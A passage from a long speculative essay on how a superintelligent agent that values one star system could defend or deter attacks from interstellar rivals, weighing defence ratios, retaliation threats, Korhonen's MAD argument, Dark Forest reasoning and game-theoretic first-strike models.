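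An agent that cared about the living things more than the planet could move them into habitats. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be anywhere in a region so large that the same attack, spread across it, would deliver only about a fifth of normal sunlight. If the agent values a species, a culture or a body of information, it could also keep copies. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups of its civilization on random orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years.

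None of this works for an agent whose goal concerns the place itself, such as keeping a particular planet in orbit around a particular star. Such an agent can use habitats and copies elsewhere only to strike back.

### Weapons and costs the estimate leaves out

Even for a mobile defender, k may be lower than the energy figures suggest. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy are probably large ones that can't dodge, and a defender that gives them up loses that energy whether or not anybody attacks. This loss should be counted as part of the energy used for defence. Millidge admits that dispersal wastes energy and slows communication, but doesn't estimate by how much. The loss might be worse for a small agent, since its main source of power is likely to be a swarm around its home star, which is an easy target.

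An attacker might also be able to set off a chain reaction, such as making a nearby star explode or collapse into a black hole, and so do enormous damage with little effort. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists several threats that might destroy a galaxy-wide civilization, including runaway self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light). A commenter on the post replies that most such disasters either can be defended against or depend on shaky physics.

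Sandberg calls even vacuum decay "only a local problem", because the expansion of the universe would carry distant regions out of its reach. That is reassuring for life in the universe as a whole but not for an agent with one star. The agent still has reason not to worry too much. The collapse would also reach the attacker's own territory, unless the attacker was extremely far away, so only a rival with little to lose would start one.

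Millidge also considers only physical weapons. He leaves out spying, propaganda and weapons nobody has yet imagined, and he expects defenders to have the advantage in cyberattacks because they have it in cryptography. A small agent could be more exposed to cyberattacks than a large one, since a single successful intrusion might disable all its defences. Estimates of this kind also have a poor record. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that castles and trenches gave defenders the advantage until new weapons took it away. The essay allows that the advantage could become permanent once there is nothing left to invent, but nobody today knows what a civilization at that stage could build.

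### Rough values for k

With these uncertainties in mind, the arithmetic supports the following rough estimates.

| Attack | k for mobile habitats spread through a galaxy | k for a planet on a known orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Far above 1 | Far below 1 |
| Relativistic projectiles | Above 1, possibly in the thousands, if the defender sees them early | Above 1 only if the defender sees them well outside its star system |
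| Invasion fleet | Far above 1 | Far above 1 while the defender's forces survive |

An attacker will normally choose the weapon that achieves its aim with the fewest resources, so the lowest value in a column matters most. For the planet, that value is the laser's. But a laser can only destroy, so a rival that needs the planet intact can't use it. A rival that wants to own the home system still has to send ships, and those ships have to defeat whatever forces the agent has kept moving.

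A rival that only fears the agent doesn't need to send ships, because it can fire from wherever it is. The power stations around its stars also have peaceful uses, so the agent may not know that anyone is preparing an attack. Defence is therefore quite promising against a greedy rival but poor against a frightened one. The fear premium also makes the frightened rival willing to spend more. If a rival with ten trillion stars would spend the value of a thousand systems to get rid of the agent, k would have to be 100,000 for the agent to stop it by spending a hundredth of the value of its own system.

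### What strong defence does to unclaimed territory

Claiming more territory would leave an agent's home planet nearly as exposed to lasers as before. Holding the million stars within 400 light-years would give the agent more power to deflect projectiles and more warning of them, but laser light would cross that region without stopping. If a rival fired from just beyond the edge, the information it used to aim would be 800 years old when the beam arrived. Even by using all of its star's light as thrust, the agent could move the star only about 200,000 kilometres in that time.

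A buffer is useful against projectiles and fleets mainly if defence is neither very strong nor hopeless. If k is high enough, the home system can hold out alone, and the agent can avoid the risk of colonies turning against it. But a high k also protects everyone else. Forethought argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. Wiblin similarly concludes that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it", so most of the universe would go to whoever arrived during a fairly short period of settlement.

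An agent that cares only about its home system wouldn't be harmed by losing a distant galaxy. The nearest stars matter more because they are a rival's best bases, and if defenders have a strong advantage, a rival that settles there can stay for good. An agent that waits until a rival is in sight may find that the rival has already fortified a star 10 light-years away. A strong defensive advantage therefore weakens the case for a large empire but strengthens the case for claiming a few nearby stars early, or at least for watching them with machines that can't copy themselves.

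A defender's advantage also makes mistakes harder to undo. If a colony drifted from its founder's goals, it would have the same advantage against the founder that the founder hoped to have against strangers, and the founder might never be able to take the star back.

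## Whether a threat of retaliation would prevent an attack

A rival with lasers can destroy a planet on a known orbit without warning and without leaving its own territory. Even if the agent can't stop the beam, a threat of retaliation, also called deterrence by punishment, works if the rival believes it would lose more by attacking than it would gain. The retaliation loss, ρ, therefore depends on how likely punishment is and how much it would destroy.

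*MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to work out whether a threat of retaliation would prevent an attack. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could still destroy the other after a surprise attack. Korhonen asks whether aliens would wipe out humanity merely because humans might threaten them one day, and concludes that they probably wouldn't.

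### Why an attacker would fear survivors and witnesses

His argument starts from seven assumptions:

1. Civilizations weigh risks against benefits and don't act at random.
2. A civilization that has no need to fear retaliation has little need to destroy anyone.
3. Technology eventually reaches a point where it can't make homes and installations much less vulnerable.
4. No defence works every time.
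5. No attack is certain to achieve everything the attacker wants.
6. A civilization may be unable to prove that its intentions are peaceful.
7. Nothing travels faster than light.

Together, the third, fourth and fifth assumptions mean that the attacker has to be almost sure of destroying every weapon the victim could use, while it is enough for the victim if a few survive and get through.

Distance makes an attack harder because the attacker's information is old. Korhonen treats the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. If a million civilizations are spread evenly through it, neighbours are about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information is at least 400 years old when its weapons arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay is almost 900 years. A young civilization can change enormously in that time, and the attacker may also have misjudged it from the start.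 Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

A mature superintelligence whose technology has stopped improving would gain less from the delay, but its weapons could still move. After 400 years, a dark ship drifting at one kilometre per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 84 times the Earth–Sun distance of its starting point. If the rival is 10 light-years away, its information is 20 years old and the radius shrinks to about four times the Earth–Sun distance.

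Survivors of an attack would know that someone is willing to destroy them, which would give them a strong reason to retaliate. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors, growing by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wants permanent safety. Machines could recover far sooner, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart needs only decades. The attacker could leave automated sentinels to kill survivors, but this would take more resources and make the attack less certain to succeed.

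Korhonen also thinks witnesses might strike the attacker to protect themselves, since a civilization that has exterminated one neighbour without provocation is dangerous to the rest. He expects many to see the attack if civilizations are close together, and the victim to have centuries to prepare if they are far apart. But witnesses may be slow or unwilling to act. Millidge expects a war between galaxies to be visible to everyone, yet thinks any intervention would take millions of years. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are relatives of the victim, such as its colonies, and an agent that has stayed at home has no such relatives.

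### The chance of being punished

Korhonen combines these difficulties in one equation. The attacker escapes punishment only if it has correctly identified its targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no third party willing and able to strike it. The chance of punishment is therefore

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party).

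The result is 0.185 if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each factor and 0.34 if it is 90 per cent sure. Korhonen doubts that an attacker could be even this confident, because it could learn to judge alien defences accurately only by fighting aliens and surviving.

He chose the percentages as examples to show how small doubts add up, and he multiplies them. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the four figures are separate estimates, the overall chance of success depends on how often the failures happen together. An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each factor could face a chance of failure as low as 0.05, if a single cause makes all four fail together, or as high as 0.20, if the failures never coincide.

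An attack could also fail without being punished. Korhonen admits that survivors might be unable to strike back, or might prefer not to draw attention to themselves. If there is an even chance that they try, an even chance that they pick the right target, and an even chance that their weapons get through, 0.185 falls to about 0.023.

The agent can also raise this number by hiding its weapons. If the attacker has only a 10 per cent chance of identifying them all, the chance of failure rises to 0.91, even if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of everything else. Multiplying that by the same three even chances gives 0.11. The agent doesn't need to make every part of an attack difficult, because one unlikely step is enough to spoil the plan.

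### How much loss would deter

A 0.185 chance of losing everything is a much greater threat than a 0.185 chance of losing a tenth. Korhonen suggests that a civilization can deter an attacker by threatening to destroy between 0.01 and 0.1 of what the attacker has. He gets the upper figure from a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities had about 24.5 million inhabitants, or 7.9 per cent of the population. He also mentions a lower estimate of about a million deaths and the destruction of much infrastructure, and notes that China has relied on being able to hit only a few large cities. A million deaths would be about a third of one per cent of Americans, so his lower figure of 0.01 is a loose rounding.

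The table multiplies the chance of punishment by the share of the attacker's possessions that the punishment would destroy.

| Share destroyed | Chance of punishment 0.023 | Chance 0.185 | Chance 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.34 |
| One tenth | 0.0023 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| One hundredth | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

With Korhonen's own probabilities, the expected loss from a threat of total destruction is above his range, the expected loss from a threat to destroy a tenth is near the bottom of it, and the expected loss from a threat to destroy a hundredth is below it. Even this comparison makes the threat look stronger than it is, because the ten-city standard describes damage that a retaliating country could count on inflicting, while these expected losses are discounted for the chance that the damage never happens.

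The Cold War figures also depend on what the two sides stood to gain. Korhonen recalls that in 1954 an advance study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it became too strong. Fear of retaliation helped to defeat such proposals, but so did moral objections and political difficulties. An alien civilization might face neither of these constraints, and might fear its neighbour much more than the US feared the Soviet Union.

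### Why small civilizations have most reason to strike first

Korhonen thinks that a civilization spread over many stars would gain little from destroying a weaker one, and might gain more from trade. He worries most about a "single-system" civilization, which can send machines between the stars but can't or won't settle other systems. A single attack could destroy it because it lives on only one or a few worlds. It can't know what aliens intend or what they are doing now, so its leaders may feel threatened by the mere existence of aliens.

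An agent with a local goal that decides to stay at home is this kind of civilization. A neighbour that understood its goal would see that it did not want to conquer anyone but could lose everything it cared about in one attack. This would give the neighbour reason to fear that the agent would strike first, which raises the fear premium, σ.

Spacecraft add to the problem because any fast ship can also serve as a weapon. By Korhonen's figures, a tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light carries about half as much energy as the world's nuclear stockpile. By his rough estimate, a telescope like Hubble could in theory detect a large, primitive probe approaching at 12 per cent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact. He warns that a human probe sent to a supposedly empty system might accidentally damage a civilization hiding there, which might then see no choice but to strike back.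 An agent that builds ships for retaliation would find it even harder to convince its neighbours that the ships are harmless.

His second assumption is that anyone with a reason to fear the agent must also have a reason to fear its retaliation. But a rival may fear what the agent will be able to do in a thousand years and have nothing to fear from it today. That rival has a strong reason to attack at once. Korhonen compares this with the period between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation therefore protects the agent only if it already has the weapons, or will have them before an attack arrives.

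### A threat with nothing left to protect

The economist Thomas Schelling examined when an enemy would believe a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, he observed that during the Cold War nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, but some people doubted that it would defend France. His rough rule was that a threat to fight for one's homeland is believable without any special effort.

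An agent with a local goal fits this rule for as long as its home survives. If an attack damaged its home system, the agent would have good reason to hit back to prevent another. Once its home was gone, retaliation would gain it nothing. Human survivors might still want revenge or safety for their descendants, but the agent would care only about a place that no longer existed. A rival that understood this would conclude that destroying the home system completely was safer than damaging it.

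Such an agent would also lose nothing it valued by retaliating, so a slight inclination to keep its word might be enough to make it do so. Schelling's usual cases are harder, because carrying out the threat would hurt the one who made it. But the agent might never be completely indifferent. It could never be certain that its home was beyond repair, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker can never be certain that it has finished. If it saw the slightest chance of rebuilding a planet, it would rather use its remaining ships for that than for revenge.

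The agent would therefore have to commit itself in advance to retaliating. Schelling suggests getting into a position where one can't fail to react, as the Greek commander Xenophon did when he placed his soldiers with their backs to a ravine they couldn't cross, so the enemy could see they had to fight. In 1959, the Soviet leader Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a threat believable: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. He also rejects the common claim that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the opponent more than the one making it, so a small agent might still be able to make a credible threat.

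Schelling doubted that a government could make automatic retaliation convincing, because the enemy would expect the government to reconsider and find a way to offer one more chance. A superintelligence could rule out reconsidering by building separate machines designed only to retaliate. It could also change its own goal so that it valued carrying out its threats, much as Bostrom suggests for keeping commitments.

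*Colder Wars* (Branwen, 2009) describes a possible automatic system, in which a fleet waits in deep space, listens for a regular signal from home, and sets off for revenge if the signal stops. Such a fleet could attack by mistake if the transmitter failed. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a million years. But Korhonen points out that interstellar weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so nothing is lost by waiting. The fleet could spend a thousand years making sure that the home system was gone.

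The rival also has to know that the fleet exists. The agent could let its neighbours watch some ships leave, and the ships could then turn off their engines, so the neighbours would know about them but not where they were. It can't do this for a rival it hasn't detected, except by broadcasting to everyone and revealing where it lives. Korhonen considers broadcasting a fairly low risk, because a suspicious listener would have to wonder whether a powerful civilization had sent the message as bait to see who would attack. But few agents would want to rely on that suspicion to protect their home.

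### What a surviving force would need

A force can retaliate only if it is outside the area the attack destroys. A galaxy-wide rival could burn everything out to Neptune's orbit, so the agent would have to keep its forces well beyond the planets or around other stars, which would itself be a small expansion.

The size of the fleet needed to retaliate depends on the rival's defences. By the earlier estimates for projectiles, overwhelming the defence of an Earth-sized planet takes about one day of a star's output if the defenders see the projectiles one light-hour away. A fleet hiding far from any star would have to carry that energy with it. Even if it wasted none, it would need about 50 trillion tonnes of hydrogen for fusion, roughly 200 times the mass of Halley's comet. If the rival had sentries a light-year out, overwhelming the defence would take about 200,000 years of a star's output,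 which no hidden fleet could carry.

Lasers would be much more effective, since a swarm of power stations around one other star could destroy the rival's planet in about a week, even from 200 light-years away. But the swarm would also be easy to find and hit, so the rival would aim at it and the agent's home star at once. A hidden force would be hard to destroy but weak. The agent could have both a hidden force and a swarm, or put swarms around several stars, but then it would be expanding, which it had hoped to avoid.

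Branwen suggests another method, which is to keep sending heavy objects towards the rival on paths that just miss it. After an attack, the agent could put them on target with only a small push. This avoids storing all the energy in one place, but the agent would have to replace the objects as they flew past, and most neighbours would not consider the constant near misses peaceful.

Forces that can fight without their owner could also turn against it, as a drifting colony might. The agent could at least make them unable to copy themselves, since retaliation doesn't require a growing population. The Wallfacer Project's *Cosmic Deterrence* recounts how, in Liu Cixin's science fiction, the defender needs no fleet because it threatens to broadcast the attacker's location to others who would destroy the attacker.

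### Knowing whom to punish

Branwen proposes systems for retaliation but doesn't think they would keep the peace. He compares interstellar war with the early Cold War, when a first strike was attractive because attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and the victim got too little warning to react. He argues that all four conditions are more extreme in space. A hidden fleet could still retaliate, but only if it could identify the attacker.

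On Earth, satellites can track a missile back to its launch site, and the isotopes in fallout can identify the country that made the bomb. Branwen imagines an attacker that sneaks into the victim's equivalent of the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and sends one of those bodies towards the inner planets. If the victim analysed the body, it would learn only that the body came from its own system. Worse, an attacker could steal a body from one civilization and send it at another, so that the victim retaliated against the wrong party.

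Disguising an attack is harder than it sounds. An object nudged out of the Kuiper Belt would take about 46 years to fall to the Earth's orbit and would arrive at about 42 kilometres per second, which would give a watchful superintelligence decades to push it aside. An attacker could make it arrive sooner, but only by using powerful engines inside the victim's own solar system, where the victim might see them. Accelerating a stolen comet as heavy as Halley's to half the speed of light would take two to three hours of a star's entire output, and the comet's owner would probably notice. Coasting projectiles and laser beams also travel in nearly straight lines, so their paths point back to where they started. Disguise is more plausible with small, fast projectiles launched from a stolen base or from interstellar space.

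In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argues that humanity's descendants could split into billions of species, so the victim of an attack could rarely be sure who had struck first. He adds that weapons may become powerful enough to prevent an effective counterattack. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) replies that isolated colonies with no shared resources have less reason to fight at all, and asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. An agent that plans for billions of years would care a great deal, though colonists who think in human lifetimes might not. The number of suspects is a better reason to doubt that a threat of retaliation would prevent an attack. But Torres is describing a crowded galaxy, whereas an agent at first contact may know of only one neighbour, though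 it would still have to consider neighbours it had never detected.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to model how uncertainty affects a threat of retaliation when one defender faces several possible attackers. It was written with cyberwarfare in mind. The defender may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. It gains something by retaliating but loses something if the target is innocent. If the gain is 0.3 of the loss, it will retaliate only when it is at least 70 per cent sure of who attacked. With two equally likely suspects it is 50 per cent sure of each, so it punishes neither.

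In this model, if one neighbour becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often too. An attacker may also imitate a notorious one. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Their model also corrects the calculation of ρ used so far. An attacker compares its chance of punishment if it attacks with its chance if it doesn't. If a rival would face retaliation with probability 0.5 after attacking, but with probability 0.2 even if it stayed peaceful, because of false alarms and attacks by others, then only the difference of 0.3 deters it.

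Baliga and colleagues' model shows that a defender benefits from committing to a retaliation plan in advance. The best plan isn't to promise more retaliation after every kind of evidence, and the defender may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. But Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender that knew who was guilty would want to retaliate, and they deliberately set aside the older question of whether it would. An agent that had lost the only place it cared about would neither gain from punishing the guilty nor lose from punishing the innocent.

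An agent that could not identify its attacker could threaten to retaliate against every plausible suspect. An attacker could then not escape retaliation by hiding its identity, and every neighbour would have a reason to protect the agent's home system. If a neighbour thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone else would destroy the home system anyway, the threat would still have 90 per cent of its deterrent effect. The policy would be monstrous, and it would give every innocent neighbour a reason to find and destroy the agent's forces before they could be used against it.

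### How large the retaliation loss could be

Korhonen measures losses as a share of what the attacker has, but a rival that wants resources should compare its losses with what it would gain. Losing one star system to capture another is a bad trade for such a rival, whether it owns ten systems or ten trillion. At a 0.185 chance of punishment, the agent would need to be able to destroy about five and a half systems' worth of value to bring ρ up to 1. The examples below use invented numbers, and their probabilities are the differences used in the game-theory model.

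| Rival | Value that retaliation could destroy, in home systems | Added chance of punishment | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on one planet, which it values at 1,000 home systems | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Has a thousand stars, with most people and industry on planets | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Has ten trillion stars, with people and industry in mobile habitats | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A threat of retaliation works best against a rival that resembles the agent. Nautilus reports a similar view from the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who thinks space habitats within the Solar System are so fragile that mutual assured destruction could keep the peace between them. A threat from one star system would do little to deter the enormous expanding civilizations in Hanson and colleagues' model, because a rival that has spread its population over mobile habitats is protected against retaliation as well as against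 a first strike.

The agent may not have to deter the whole of a civilization that has spread to many systems. Korhonen notes that distant colonies would probably decide for themselves whether to fight their neighbours, and that his argument about single-system civilizations also applies to them. The colony nearest the agent might have only one or two worlds to lose, and help from the rest of its civilization could be centuries away. That colony would have as much to fear from retaliation as any other small civilization, and the same reasons to strike first.

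## Whether fear of unknown neighbours leads to a first strike

How strongly fear would push a rival to attack depends on the fear premium, σ. A rough estimate of σ is the chance that the agent would one day attack the rival, multiplied by what the rival would lose in that attack, in units of what the home system is worth to the rival.

### How much one star system could frighten a rival

In the examples of retaliation, the agent could destroy 1,000 home systems' worth of value if the rival lived on one planet, 50 if it had a thousand stars, and 0.5 if it had ten trillion. If each rival sees a 1 per cent chance that the agent will attack without provocation, its expected loss from such an attack, σ, is 10, 0.5 and 0.005 respectively. The expected losses from retaliation were 100, 10 and 0.1, so each rival expects to lose more by striking the agent than by leaving it alone. Because the agent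 would use the same weapons in both cases, the comparison depends on whether it is more likely to retaliate than to attack unprovoked.

The estimate changes greatly if the agent might grow. Suppose the rival with ten trillion stars sees a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will one day expand and take a tenth of them. A tenth is a trillion systems, so the expected loss is a million systems and σ is a million. Even if the chance is one in a trillion, σ is 1, and removing the agent is worth as much to the rival as owning the agent's home. These numbers are invented, but they show that σ depends mostly on what a rival believes about the distant future.

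σ would be low if defenders have a strong advantage, because the agent could then compete only for unclaimed stars. It would also be low if the rival holds every star around the home system, because the agent would have nowhere to grow. The fear premium is therefore likely to be highest when two civilizations meet with a lot of empty territory between them.

### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known argument that fear leads to a first strike comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Liu takes as axioms that every civilization needs above all to survive and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it is peaceful, and so on without end. He also adds a "technological explosion", in which a weak civilization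 overtakes a strong one before the two can exchange many messages. Liu concludes that the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters who keep silent and shoot anyone they find.

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, a blog post with computer-checked proofs, shows that the two axioms don't lead to this conclusion on their own. Civilizations that obeyed both could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced treaties, if attacks nearly always failed, or if they were close enough to interact often. Ou's formal model leaves out the limited supply of matter, so attacks in it come from fear alone. This makes the argument relevant to an agent with a local goal, which doesn't want anyone else's matter but could still frighten others.

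The chain of suspicion is weaker than it looks. Let π be the chance that a stranger would strike whatever happens. One tempting calculation says that a peaceful stranger, aware of this danger, will strike out of fear with the same probability π, which raises the danger, which raises the fear again. After n rounds the estimated danger is

r<sub>n</sub> = 1 − (1 − π)<sup>n+1</sup>.

If π is 1 per cent, the danger reaches 64 per cent after 100 rounds and eventually approaches certainty. But the calculation assumes that a peaceful civilization that sees a 5 per cent danger has a 5 per cent chance of attacking. A civilization that weighs its options would attack only if the danger passed some threshold. If everyone's threshold is 20 per cent and π is 1 per cent, no peaceful civilization attacks, and the danger stays at 1 per cent. Ou originally claimed in the post that fear always grows to certainty,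 but withdrew the claim in September 2026.

### The Hobbesian trap as a game

Ou's threshold comes from a game between two civilizations that have found each other. Each can strike or wait. A strike destroys its target with probability q. If it fails, the target knows who fired and strikes back with the same chance of success. The table shows the agent's expected loss when q is 0.8, counting the loss of its home as 1 and the launch of a strike as 0.01. The rival's losses are the same with the roles reversed.

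| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 0 | 0.80 |
| Agent strikes | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The agent's loss from striking is the launch cost plus 0.2 × 0.8, the chance that its strike fails and the rival's reply succeeds. Both sides do best if both wait. But if the agent expects the rival to strike, striking first cuts its loss from 0.80 to 0.17, and the rival can reason the same way. This is a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which two sides that would both rather have peace attack because each fears that the other will strike first.

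Which way the game goes depends on how confident each side is in the other's restraint. In a symmetric game like this one, a choice is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. Against such an opponent the agent loses 0.40 on average by waiting and 0.17 by striking, so striking is risk-dominant. If strikes succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, waiting would cost 0.15 on average and striking 0.22, so waiting would be risk-dominant. In general, striking pays if the chance that the other side will strike is above

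r* = 1 − q + c/q,

where c is the launch cost. In the table's example r* is about 21 per cent. If c is close to zero, striking is risk-dominant when q is greater than (1 − π)/2. Ou proves that when each side can measure q only with a small error, both end up making the risk-dominant choice.

In the table, a successful strike stops the other side from attacking. Between stars, it stops only the attacks that the other side hasn't launched by the time the strike lands. If the rival is 10 light-years away and both sides use lasers, a beam fired today prevents only attacks that the rival would launch more than 10 years from now. Fear of an attack this year therefore gives the agent no reason to strike. It has to fear what the rival will do later, which leaves more room for caution than two armies have when they face each other across a border.

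The game also assumes that the two sides are equally strong and have found each other. Ou dropped these assumptions in two simulations. In the first, 100 equally strong civilizations inherited their habits from survivors, and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The formula favours striking in that case, but striking died out almost completely. Most victims hadn't yet found the civilization that destroyed them, so killing them removed little danger, and failed or visible strikes exposed the attacker.

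In the second simulation, civilizations grew at different rates and made decisions using Ou's formulas. Those with no hostile intentions struck 68 per cent of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1 per cent of those about their own size, and none that were larger. Removing the hostile civilizations made almost no difference. First strikes nearly disappeared when Ou increased what an attacker loses by striking from 0.0005 to 0.05 of the loss from being destroyed, and stopped altogether when no civilization could grow. Ou chose the settings and warns that the simulations illustrate the theory and aren't evidence about the universe. They still suggest that a small agent has most to fear from a large neighbour that would lose little by attacking and doesn't know whether the agent will stay small.

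### What other models of contact assume

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, derive the trap from the philosophy of language. On an influential view, words get their meaning from how speakers use them, so nobody can learn an unknown language without watching its speakers act in a shared situation. Radio signals between stars offer no shared situation and no quick replies, so the two sides could never understand each other. Since neither could reassure the other, they argue, attacking would be the risk-dominant choice. They conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival and that information about where aliens live would be dangerous.

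Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player Cold War game between the United States and the Soviet Union to first contact by analogy, according to *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam 2026), which compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike a neighbour. They also wrote that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. Their result depends on the Cold War payoffs as well as on the assumption that the two sides can't communicate. Under Ou's payoffs, two civilizations that can't communicate still do better to wait if strikes usually fail and few strangers are hostile. The assumption that they can't communicate is also less plausible for an agent that plans for billions of years, because it could exchange 2,500 messages with a neighbour 200 light-years away in a million years if neither attacked in the meantime.

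*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilizations that are unsure of one another's intentions. Each has a technology level that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a higher level lets it see and attack farther. On its turn, a civilization hides, attacks or does nothing, depending on what it predicts the others will do. Some civilizations assume that the others act at random, and more sophisticated ones assume that the others are also making predictions. Selfish civilizations attacked often when they believed the others were selfish too. Even civilizations that preferred not to destroy anyone sometimes attacked a growing neighbour, because they weren't sure what it would want once it was strong.

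These attacks are attractive partly because they can't go wrong. Every civilization knows where the others are, attacks arrive instantly, and a stronger civilization always destroys a weaker one completely. Kuusela and Roy say they chose this special case deliberately, in contrast with Korhonen, who thinks uncertainty about these things would deter attackers. In Ou's formula, their assumption makes q equal to 1, and r* falls to the cost of the strike. Kuusela and Roy treat that cost as mainly moral. A civilization that considered destroying a neighbour a tenth as bad as being destroyed would therefore attack once it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would otherwise destroy it.

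*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues that mutual fear might not lead to a first strike, because finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many undiscovered others. If there are many and the neighbour has survived, something may be stopping them from attacking one another. Each side could then assume that the other probably won't attack, so neither would need to strike first out of fear.

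The argument depends on one neighbour being evidence of many, which seems reasonable if civilizations appear independently. But the neighbour could be the nearest colony of a single civilization that has spread quietly. There would then be many settlements but no peace between strangers to explain. The argument also doesn't identify what keeps the others from attacking each other. If strong defences or vigilant neighbours deter attacks, the agent might have the same protection. But if the others survive by hiding well, their survival doesn't suggest that an agent somebody has already found is safe.

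The gloomiest result comes from Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, who turn Liu's novels into a series of games. In one of them, as Dam describes it, many civilizations discover the same planet and any of them can destroy it anonymously. Destroying it is worth v to each of them and costs c to whoever does it, so each hopes that somebody else will. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the standard solution, where every player launches with the same probability, the chance that none of N civilizations launches is

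(c/v)<sup>N/(N−1)</sup>.

If c, the cost of a launch, is a tenth of v, each civilization's gain from the planet's destruction, then ten civilizations leave the planet alone about 8 per cent of the time, although each launches with a probability of only 23 per cent. As the number of civilizations grows, the planet's chance of survival approaches 10 per cent. The game assumes that v is greater than c for everyone and that nobody can trace the attack. In the terms used here, σ is already large and the retaliation loss is zero. If c were greater than v, nobody would launch, however many civilizations there were.

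### When nobody knows who else is there

Ten of Dam's sixteen treatments assume that everyone involved is known. Dam chose the sixteen by judgement, so the proportion can't be generalised to the wider literature. The assumption is a strong one for space, where an agent can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby. Dam's own model doesn't make it. In the model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found a neighbour, and it can strike the neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents it hasn't found may attack it, help it or destroy the neighbour, possibly in response to its choice. For an agent with a local goal, survival can stand for keeping the home system intact.

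The clearest case for a first strike is a neighbour that is certain to attack in every step after the first. In Dam's example, nobody attacks the agent in the first step, and it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which it isn't attacked. The neighbour's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's strikes 90 per cent. Over three steps, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If no unseen agent acts, striking gains it 0.72 of a step.

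Now add the worst possible stranger. It destroys the aggressor whatever the agent does, then attacks the agent if the agent struck and protects it if the agent held back. Against this stranger, striking loses the agent almost 0.9 of a step. If w is the probability that any unseen agent acts, striking is sure to be better on average only while

(1 − w) × 0.722 ≥ w × 0.9,

that is, while w is no more than about 0.445. The same calculation gives much lower thresholds over longer periods.

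| Later steps | Gain from striking if no unseen agent acts | Most that striking could lose | Threshold for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 steps | 0.9 steps | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 steps | 4.5 steps | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.3 steps | 179 steps | 0.039 |

The gain in the second column levels off because the agent has a 10 per cent chance of perishing from other causes in each step, so it can expect to last only about ten steps even if it removes the aggressor. A powerful protector could keep it alive for all 200. The threshold of 0.039 therefore applies to a fragile agent that a stranger might rescue. If strangers can't help, Dam's thresholds for 2, 6 and 200 steps are 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474. If they can help but the agent's background risk is 0.1 per cent per step, the threshold over 200 steps is still about 0.45.

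Distance also helps. Over six steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the agent assumes that no stranger is close enough to respond before the fifth later step. But the agent can't be certain of that, because a stranger it has missed could be nearby.

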